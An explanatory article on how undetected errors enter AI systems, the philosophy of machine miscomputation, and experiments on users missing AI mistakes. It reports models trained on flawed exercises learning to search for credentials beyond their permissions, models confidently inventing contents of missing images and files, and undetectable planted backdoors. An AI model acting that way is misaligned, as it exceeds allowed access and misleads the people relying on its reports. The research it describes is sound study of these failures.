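# Undetected errors in AI systems and who is responsible for them

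## How does an AI system produce an answer, and where can an error enter?

An undetected error in an AI system is a wrong output that the user does not notice. The output can be a figure, a sentence, a medical finding, computer code or an action such as a payment. People act on answers they believe, so the mistake may be found only weeks later, if at all, in a set of accounts or a patient's file. By then its origin can be hard to establish, because an answer depends on whoever gathered the training data, whoever trained the model, whoever wrote the software around it and the user who asked the question.

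Most of the systems discussed here are assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and products that other companies build on them. Each is built around a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote one by one. The model is only part of the product. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

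In an invented example, a bookkeeper gives an AI assistant four bills and asks, "What do the March invoices come to?" Three are plain invoices for €1,200, €850 and €640. The fourth, a courier's bill for €310, is headed "Statement", stamped "Paid" and dated 1 April, although the courier made the deliveries in March. The bookkeeper wants the cost of everything the firm bought in March, which is €3,000. The assistant answers, "The March invoices come to €2,690." It has left out the courier's bill, and the error could have entered at any stage from the gathering of the training data to the wording of the question.

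### Data and training

Developers start by collecting huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data that other models generated. Errors in such material can pass into the model. Suppose the people who labelled a collection of business papers assumed that every paper headed "statement" was an account summary, which repeats amounts from earlier bills and so does not belong in a total. A model that learned from those labels would tend to leave out any paper with that heading, including the courier's. Outsiders would struggle to find the faulty labels. Anthropic's (2026) public summary of the training data for another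 model, Claude Opus 5, describes the web sources only in broad terms, as including most forms of publicly available online data.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a training program feeds the material through a neural network. The network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. When the network's output differs from the target, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. By the end, the weights encode many regularities of language and the world that nobody wrote as rules.

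That makes it harder to say what counts as a fault. Engineers can check ordinary software against its specification, a statement of what the program should do. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) separate the training sample, the training engine (the program that does the training) and the resulting learned model. They argue that the learned model has no proper functional specification, because its function emerges from running the engine on the sample. An engineer can still look for a wrong label in the data or a wrong setting in the engine, and test totals against the true sum. But the model contains no line reading "leave out statements" for the engineer to correct, and philosophers dispute whether such a machine can make a mistake of its own.

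After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful one through post-training. They give it good answers to imitate, reward outputs that human raters prefer and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that a program can verify as correct. A badly designed exercise at this stage rewards the wrong habit. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises opened on a login screen without supplying the password, and so rewarded guessing common passwords. When it gave its models other computer tasks without login details, all of them searched for credentials in every run. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use exercises either rewarded shortcuts or allowed them, and Anthropic withdrew those exercises until it could improve them.

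Even a well-trained model can make mistakes. When the bookkeeper presses Enter, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, software picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and the model may leave out the courier's bill on one run and include it on the next. Mistakes can also be tiny. In a few cases that Anthropic found while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, the model had replaced an internal web address with a nearly identical one that had the wrong ending. Many systems also write out step-by-step working before they answer. This stated reasoning may differ from what actually produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of it.

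### Software, instructions and tools

The software that people wrote around the model combines the bookkeeper's question with standing instructions, earlier messages and the contents of files into one long text, which it gives to the model. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so the software selects what to keep. If a bug in this selection cuts off the last page of the upload, the total will be wrong even though the model correctly adds the three bills it receives. Developers have traced real failures to faults in surrounding software.

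The software can change which model answers a question, as well as the text that model receives. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the instructions given to that model in the company's chat apps, describes safeguards that redirect some questions from the more capable Claude Fable models to Opus 5. These safeguards took effect, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. The instructions also describe reminders that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message under certain conditions. Anyone investigating a wrong answer therefore has to establish which model produced it and what text that model received.

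Such instructions make up the system prompt, which a developer places before the user's message. The prompt can also supply facts. According to Opus 5's system prompt, the prompt is the model's only source for the fact that Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls. A false date there would lead to a false date in the answer. In the bookkeeper's case, the company that sells the assistant might have written a prompt for chasing debts that told the model to ignore paid bills, then reused it for bookkeeping. The model would follow that instruction and leave out the courier's bill. Whether the bookkeeper could discover this depends on the product. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about these tools, notes that Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer chat apps but not those of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its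 products for programming and office work. A business that builds on another company's model can write its own prompt, and its customers may never see it.

Many assistants also have tools, such as programs that open files or search the web. An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. Suppose the file reader fails on the courier's bill and returns an empty page without an error message. The model may total only the other three bills, or it may invent an amount for the fourth.

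Models have readily invented details of images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) put questions about pictures in 20 subject areas to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but left out the pictures. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions that are common in such tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. In the same way, a user whose upload fails gets a confident description of a file the model never received.

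In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour to training, which works by reducing a penalty for wrong answers, called the loss. The lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the image exceeds the lowest for one that uses it by exactly I(A; V | Q), where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. This is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When questions give their answers away, it is close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the image. Invoices ought to be safer in this respect, since nobody can guess €3,000 from the bookkeeper's question. But for invoices too, ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss depends on how the model responds to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the image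 that most often goes with such a question.

They added the missing cases by retraining ten openly available models, some of them several times, with examples in which the image was blank or showed something else and the right response was to decline. On a held-out test, the share of blank or wrong images that drew an unsupported answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, which in bookkeeping would be somebody else's invoice. The retraining also led one model to wrongly decline questions whose image was good, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs.

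Commercial developers have also worked on the problem. The system prompt for Opus 5 includes a warning that a file may be absent even if the user's message implies it is there. Anthropic also tests for "input hallucination", which it defines as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. It reports that Mythos 5.1 does this significantly less than its earlier models.

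### The question and its reader

The fault may also lie in the request. "The March invoices" can mean bills with a March date or bills for things the firm bought in March. The courier's bill, dated 1 April, does not count on the first reading, so €2,690 is correct. The bookkeeper meant the second reading but did not say so, and only that intention makes the answer wrong. A clarifying question would have helped, but developers do not want an assistant that asks one every time. The prompt for Opus 5 contains an instruction to try even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification.

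The last step is reading the answer. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people judge answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to separate correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. "The March invoices come to €2,690" is well formed, and the amount is of a plausible size. The reader may also be another program. In a pipeline, where each automated step's output is the next step's input, a payment program could use the €2,690 without any person looking at it. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if a person or program checks an invoice field at all, that checker did not see the model's input.

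### Three senses of "undetectable"

People may call an error undetectable when it only went undetected. The bookkeeper had all four bills and could have added them up in a minute, so a user with more time or more suspicion would have caught the error.

Suppose the bookkeeper forwards the one-line answer to a manager who has never seen the bills. However carefully the manager reads it, they will find nothing wrong. For the manager, the error is undetectable in the strict sense that nobody can recognise it from what the system or the sender has provided. Whether an error is undetectable depends on how the answer is presented as much as on the error itself. If the answer came with a list of the bills in the total, a manager who knew about the courier could notice the error.

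A model can also contain faults that no practical test of the model would detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant such faults deliberately. Accidental faults can escape testing because they are rare. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated investigations, and it accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. A user with a calculator might still catch a wrong total caused by such a fault, but nobody could have certified beforehand that the model was free of it.

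### Cause, detection and responsibility

The bookkeeper sees the same sentence whichever of the six faults caused it, so identifying the fault requires evidence from outside the sentence.

| Cause of the €2,690 | What would help to reveal it | Who can look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training data | The labelled examples; tests with many papers headed "Statement" | The model's developer; for the tests, any user |
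| Slip by the model | Several runs of the same request | Any user |
| Memory bug | The exact text that reached the model | The company that runs the software |
| Misleading system prompt | The prompt itself | The company that wrote it, and users if it publishes the prompt |
| Failed file read | The trace, a record of each step's inputs, outputs and tool calls | The company that runs the software |
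| Ambiguous request | The question, next to what the user meant | The bookkeeper |

Catching the error takes much less knowledge than explaining it. With the bills on the desk, the bookkeeper could have found the missing €310 in every one of these cases without knowing anything about models or file readers. So people who did nothing to cause an error can still be in a position to catch it, and there can be several of them. For example, if the file reader failed, its developers could have made it display a warning, and the company that sells the assistant could have tested it with a damaged file.

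Knowing what caused the error and who could have caught it does not settle who is responsible for it. If the firm files accounts with the wrong figure, the tax office will probably hold the firm responsible, even though the firm did not write the file reader and never saw it fail. The firm may have a claim against the seller of the assistant, depending on their contract and the law, and the seller may have one against the model's developer. Buda and colleagues describe responsibility as flowing back and forth among those who train, test, validate and use a system. In some cases, none of these people seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

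## Can a machine make a mistake, or only the people who built it?

When an AI bookkeeping assistant leaves out a bill, most people would say that it made a mistake. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that machines do what their construction makes them do, and that only the people who design, build or use them can make mistakes. The dispute goes back to an objection that Turing (1950) addressed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The objection was that a machine could never pass for a person in a typed conversation, because its perfect arithmetic would give it away.

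Turing first replies that a machine programmed to pass for a person would give some wrong answers on purpose. In one of his sample dialogues, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

His second reply is that the objection confuses two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, as when a worn switch drops a digit. Philosophers tend to discuss abstract machines, which by definition cannot make such errors because they are mathematical fictions with no parts to wear out. "Errors of conclusion" arise only when people attach a meaning to the output. A machine that types a false sentence has made one, even if every part of it works. Turing gives the example of a machine that only types "0 = 1", and then a more realistic one that draws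 general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results," he writes. Elsewhere in the paper he notes that people make this kind of error too, since most English children decide, from the people they have met, that everybody speaks English.

An error of conclusion therefore need not involve a broken part or a bad design. The child's way of reasoning is sensible, but it led to a wrong conclusion because the evidence was limited. If a machine built to pass for a person answered 105621, the sum would be wrong, but the machine would be doing exactly what its designer wanted.

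### Levels of a program

Later philosophers asked at what stage of making a program errors enter. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified errors using levels of abstraction, which are successive descriptions of the same system, from its purpose down to its hardware. Each level has to implement the one above it.

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) illustrates the levels with a program for factorials. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 24. The specification is to obtain the factorial of a whole number. The next level defines the function, which takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The algorithm is the level after that. It returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one below it. A programmer then writes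 the algorithm in a programming language, and a computer with enough memory runs it.

Fresco and Primiero distinguish four classes of error, which the factorial program can illustrate.

| Class | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Someone misunderstands what the level above requires | The designer thinks a factorial is a sum |
| Failure | Someone states a requirement wrongly or carries it out badly | The algorithm lacks the rule for an input of 0, so the calculation has no end point |
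| Slip | The code breaks the rules of the programming language | The programmer forgets a bracket |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware fails while the program runs | A faulty memory chip changes a digit |

Programming tools now catch most slips before anyone runs the program. The other errors can be hard to tell apart by looking at the program's output. If a factorial algorithm adds where it should multiply, the program returns 11 for an input of 4, whether the designer misunderstood factorials or understood them and wrote the wrong symbol. Three of the four classes of error describe something a person did, and only the operational malfunction happens in the machine.

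### Why a copy of a program cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. They contrast it with a car's starter motor that has a few missing teeth, which malfunctions because it starts the engine less often than other motors of its type. Copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy can be less reliable than the rest. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, the fault is in the disc.

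Suppose a programmer means to multiply x by y but writes x + y. Every copy of the program will reliably add the two numbers instead. Floridi and colleagues hold that each copy should be judged against the program as written, and by that standard nothing is wrong with it. What people call software malfunctions are typically "design errors for which only the designer can be deemed responsible".

A correct program can still go wrong because of a bug in the compiler, the tool that translates the programmer's code into machine instructions. Floridi and colleagues argue that the compiler's designers are then at fault, because the compiler is also a program and the same argument applies to it.

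Floridi and colleagues treat harmful side effects in much the same way. An update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file Windows needed to start. Several thousand computers would not start after installing the update. Krinsath reports in *Follow-up on EVE's Boot.ini Issue* that the game's publisher later explained it had used a different installer from its normal one. Since every copy of the update had the same flaw, no copy was defective compared with the others. Floridi and colleagues allow only that a whole program can misfunction in a loose sense, when a comparable program does the same job without the harm.

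The argument about copies is sound, but it shows only that nobody can blame one copy in particular. To blame the designer, Floridi and colleagues also need the premise that whatever is not a hardware fault is somebody's design error. That premise is plausible in the x + y example, where anyone who reads the line can see the wrong symbol.

### Can a working machine miscompute?

A related dispute concerns "miscomputation", the idea that a machine can carry out a computation and get it wrong. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini argues that any adequate account of computing must allow for it. His example is a bug in the floating-point unit of Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a recall. He counts both system malfunctions and some results of mistakes by designers, programmers and users as miscomputations.

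Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that computers never miscompute. He had already argued in 2014 that a programmer's error does not make the machine miscompute, because a computer transforms digits according to rules built into it and has no access to what the programmer wanted. If it runs the program it was given, it has computed correctly, even if the result is unwelcome. In 2020 he extended the argument to hardware faults. An AND gate is a small circuit that outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, whereas an OR gate needs only one. Suppose a firm's payment system uses an AND gate to release money when two managers have approved, and damage turns it into an OR gate. The firm now pays out on a single approval. Dewhurst would agree that the gate is damaged, but he would say that it correctly computes OR.

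His practical concern is that using "miscomputation" for programming errors, manufacturing defects and hardware faults obscures the fact that they need different diagnoses and repairs. He does not want to ban the word from casual use.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps the category of miscomputation by separating what a system computes, which depends only on its internal structure, from what it should compute, which depends at least partly on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions. A system miscomputes when it computes something other than what it should. The damaged gate miscomputes because it computes OR when it should compute AND. A machine that its designer built wrongly from the start also miscomputes. A machine with a dead battery does not, because it computes nothing.

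Dewhurst accepts that this kind of mismatch explains what people usually mean by miscomputation, but he would use "computation" only for what the system actually does. By this point the two disagree mainly about vocabulary. Both hold that the standard that makes OR the wrong answer comes from outside the gate.

Tucker's version is the more useful one for investigating an error because the investigator must say whose standard the machine missed. He notes that two people may intend different things for the same device, which could then miscompute by one person's standard but not the other's. In the earlier example, if the seller designed the assistant to add up bills with a March date, its total of €2,690 was correct by the seller's standard but not by the bookkeeper's.

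### What changes when the machine learns

These accounts were developed for programs that people write, where somebody decides at each level what the program should do. Turing saw that learning machines would be different. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas in ordinary computing the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. He added that learnt processes never produce complete certainty, because if they did they could not be unlearnt.

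Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no proper specification of its own, so an engineer has no top level against which to check everything below. They conclude that one should always assess a learned model together with its training sample and training engine. They then distinguish errors of design, prediction and justification.

Design errors lie in the sample or the engine. Here Buda and colleagues reuse the older classes, with "mistake" for choices that contradict each other and "failure" for something left out. One of their mistakes concerns the loss that training reduces. For yes-or-no questions a common loss is

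−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p is the model's output, read as the probability of "yes". The formula only makes sense if p lies between 0 and 1. If an engineer combines it with a final layer that can output any number from zero upwards, p may come out as 1.4, and the formula then asks for the logarithm of a negative number. An example of a failure is an engineer who forgets to set how many examples the engine should process at a time, so that an unsuitable default takes over. The mislabelled "statements" in the bookkeeping example would be a design error in the sample. Anthropic's computer-use exercises that rewarded password guessing also belong among the design errors.

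A prediction error is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth. Buda and colleagues regard such errors as inevitable for two reasons. The first is the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all methods of learning to classify perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. This is weak support because the average covers countless data sets that nobody will ever meet, so the theorem does not show that a model must fail at a particular job such as adding invoices.

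Their second reason is better. They write the truth as Y = F(X) + ε, where X is the information the model receives, F is the best rule for getting from X to the answer, and ε is the effect of everything that X leaves out. Training yields only an approximation to F, written F̂. The error on any one case is therefore

Y − F̂(X) = [F(X) − F̂(X)] + ε.

Better data or a better engine can shrink the part in brackets but cannot remove ε. But ε depends on which inputs people choose to give the model. A model that receives only the heading of each bill cannot identify which bills are for March deliveries. If it also receives the delivery dates, it can learn much of what looked like noise. An "irreducible" error may therefore result from somebody's choice of inputs.

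Other prediction errors are harder to connect with any choice. Buda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. An image classifier that otherwise performed well then labelled it a gibbon, with high confidence. Similar errors occur with ordinary, unaltered pictures when textures, colours or lighting mislead the model.

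### A right answer for a wrong reason

In the third kind, an error of justification, the answer may be correct. The standard example is a classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. The wolves in the training photographs often stood in front of snow. The researchers used LIME, a technique that estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer, and found that the classifier was relying on the background.

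Ordinary testing might miss this. Suppose that 95 of 100 wolf photographs contain snow and 95 of 100 dog photographs do not. A classifier that answers "wolf" only when there is snow gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. If the test photographs come from the same collection, it will score about as well on them. If someone then uses it in summer, when there is no snow, it will label every wolf a dog.

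The winter photographs fit neither of Turing's categories, because no part of the machine is broken and the sentence "This is a wolf" is true. Buda and colleagues still count this as an error because the machine relied on snow, which does not justify the conclusion. A user who sees only the word "wolf" beside a picture of a wolf has no reason to suspect an error.

Calling this an error assumes that the classifier should go by the animal. The people who wanted a wolf detector had that rule in mind, but the training goal didn't include it. The goal rewarded matching the labels, and the snow was a good way to match them. They could have brought the rule into the training by adding examples of wolves on grass and dogs in snow. The model relies on the wrong evidence because the sample was badly designed.

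The categories can overlap in other ways. Buda and colleagues describe systems in which one model turns words into lists of numbers and a second model trains on those lists. If the first model represents a word badly, that is a prediction error in the first model and a design error in the second.

### Where the missing specification leaves the error

Without a specification, the error might seem to be the machine's. A programmer typed the plus sign in x + y, but nobody at any level wrote, approved or knew about "snow means wolf". Calling it the designers' error holds them to a decision they never made.

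But the argument about specifications shows only that the model has no specification of its own, and people can still have a standard for it. According to Tucker, a designer's intention is enough to settle what a system should compute, even if no one has translated it into a design. Buda and colleagues rely on such standards themselves when they define two further kinds of error from the point of view of the people involved. An implementation miscomputation occurs when the system carries out the designer's intentions badly. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows.

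Buda and colleagues illustrate the second kind with 64 tests of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator between August 2024 and May 2025. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork produced realistic pictures of varied people. A request for "a person holding a knife" produced cartoonish male characters, including a tomato, holding wooden spoons. When "in the kitchen" was added, the pictures were realistic and included a knife. Buda and colleagues attribute the cartoons to automatic measures against violent or biased pictures. The missing knife was an error by the user's standard, but if they are right, Microsoft may have preferred a spoon to a violent picture.

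Even the designer's standard can be ambiguous. Buda and colleagues discuss a system that sorts faces by gender and is given a photo of a man whose features its training data associate with women. The answer "male" would be correct but depart from the pattern in the data, while "female" would fit the pattern but be wrong about the man. They think either answer can count as a miscomputation, depending on whether one compares it with the training sample or with the world. For most purposes the world is the better reference, because a user wants to know about the man in the picture and has probably never seen the training sample.

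The argument that copies cannot malfunction applies almost unchanged to learned models, because all copies of a model have the same weights. The software may pick different words on different runs, but the probabilities behind the choice are the same for every copy, so no copy is defective compared with the others. The further premise that every remaining fault is a design error does not hold for learned models. A learned model may give a wrong answer even though nobody made a bad choice of data, settings or training goal. Turing's machine that reasons from particular cases is an early example.

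Without a specification, engineers lack the intermediate descriptions they would have used to locate the fault, but this alone does not settle whether the error belongs to the machine or to the people who trained it. If investigators can trace an error to a particular choice, such as the wolf photographs, it makes sense to attribute it to whoever made that choice. If they cannot, the model has still made what Turing called an error of conclusion, but that term describes the output and does not assign blame. That leaves the decision to rely on a method that was bound to fail occasionally, perhaps without anyone checking its answers. Whether anyone deserves blame for that decision is a separate moral question.

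The view that designers are responsible for every software fault has drawn criticism even for conventional programs. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that this view rests on two assumptions, and they reject both. "Complete control" means that the engineer determines everything the machine does, and "self-containedness" means that the software is a closed unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people and programs help make and run it. Results can therefore be bad even when no hardware failed and nobody made a design error. In a short summary of the work, *Can't software malfunction?*, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who, if anyone, could have anticipated it.

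Buda and colleagues share the worry that level-based accounts assign too much responsibility to the people who develop and train a model, but they doubt that de Haas and Houkes have reduced the responsibility of engineers as a group. They point out that in the EVE Online case, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the engineers at Microsoft, whose system should have refused to delete a file it needed. Buda and colleagues propose judging correctness by the requirements of everyone who trains, tests and uses the system, as well as by the specification. This suits AI products, in which one company's model often runs inside another company's software under instructions from a third party. But the proposal does not include a way to divide responsibility among these people, which Buda and colleagues leave to later work.

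Some engineers have long assumed that faults will remain. Petricek, in slides for a 2015 conference, describes approaches that treat miscomputation as a normal part of running a program. He quotes the programmer Joe Armstrong's advice to "let it crash" when an error occurs and leave the repair to another process. That works when a fault stops the program or sets off an alarm. But an assistant that leaves out a courier's bill still prints a total, and unless someone has built in a check, only the reader can catch the error.

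## How often do users miss errors in what AI tells them?

In several experiments, people accepted between half and four-fifths of the wrong AI answers they saw. The rate depends on the task, the people and what the researchers counted. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have missed the error, but they may also have suspected it and had no better answer, or they may have been likely to make the same mistake alone. To separate these cases, researchers need a comparison group that does the task without AI or with advice from another source.

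### Puzzles and film trivia

The most widely reported figure is 79.8%, from three experiments described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." The experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one question.

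The questions were seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some trials and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

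In the first experiment, a laboratory study with 359 people, participants followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the trials where the chatbot would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such trials.

Many of them would have been wrong anyway. The 121 participants who had no chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is a better measure of the harm than 79.8%. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Participants could have caught the chatbot's errors by looking harder, since each puzzle contains everything needed to check the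 answer.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model that answered almost all the questions wrong. Some stronger models were often right about most of the questions, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

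A participant who did not remember the film could not tell from the answer that it was wrong. But participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask for its advice. In another, people without AI got 28% of the questions right, while people with access to it got 10% and reported more than twice as much confidence. Some of those with access must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. The others may have been unable to detect the AI's error, but they could still have noticed that they did not know the answer.

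### Errors in plain sight

People also leave errors uncorrected when the evidence is on the same page. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise deserved an 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and a 2 in the other, where only one was. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that the proposed grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, and then entered their own grade.

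A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off. For the exercise that deserved an 8, teachers were on average 1.39 points off if the proposal was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 points off if it was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. For the exercise that deserved a 2, teachers were off by more, 1.8 to 1.9 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore left part of the error uncorrected whichever source it was attributed to, and the AI label increased the error only when the proposed grade was too harsh.

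The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as a competent grader. But they asked about competence only after the grading, and they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The teachers also had little reason to be thorough, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

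Business users in one study did not check AI output reliably, even when given stronger reasons to do so. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of a fictional television company's sales. Participants read plain-language descriptions of the methods and results but did not see the code. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

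Even so, participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another, it kept advertising and other influences on sales within their past ranges, and nobody objected, although spending more than before is an obvious option. Participants were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing that something was missing, which suggests that users may also miss errors such as the courier's bill that the bookkeeping assistant left out. The sample was small. The study also cannot show whether participants would have checked a colleague more carefully, because nobody reviewed the same analyses under a human analyst's name.

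Programmers can read and run the code an AI writes, but they too miss errors that automatic checks don't catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed an automatic check, or defective code that passed the check. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that produced no evidence about the defect, and others misread evidence of it. A test of what the task required could have exposed the defect.

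Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily make them better at checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

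### Experts and novices

Users who know the subject catch more errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

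| Radiologists | Normal share rated correctly | Share rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them saw the image and otherwise rated about four in five mammograms correctly, so they could have caught most of the errors. The percentages do not apply directly to hospitals, where the systems are real and may be wrong more or less often.

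Novices may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the results of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the models' responses were biased.

In two other experiments, professional training made no apparent difference. DHInsights, a health news site, reports that an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Physicians then saw patient outcomes that were enough to show the classification was wrong, but their judgements of the treatment still followed the classification. In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians missed that too. An earlier study of people without medical training had very similar results. Medical knowledge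 may have been of little use because finding the error meant keeping count of who recovered and who did not.

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them less often. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were comfortable with technology, and no clear effect on the others. Some of these differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that enthusiasts are better at checking AI's answers.

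People can trust an AI too little in general and still miss its confident errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) again found that people responded too weakly to the AI, this time in an online fact-checking experiment, but they made less effort when its prediction was confident. Training can also make wrong answers sound convincing.

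### Warnings, rewards and time

General warnings have had little effect. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave secondary-school students maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Some had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, but they adopted wrong suggestions no less often than the control group.

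A warning about a specific weakness can do more. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for such tasks. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them. The maths warning had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths. Some said they had always trusted ChatGPT with maths. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. These results concern how often students checked, but people can check an answer and still miss the error, as the experiments with programmers and business users show.

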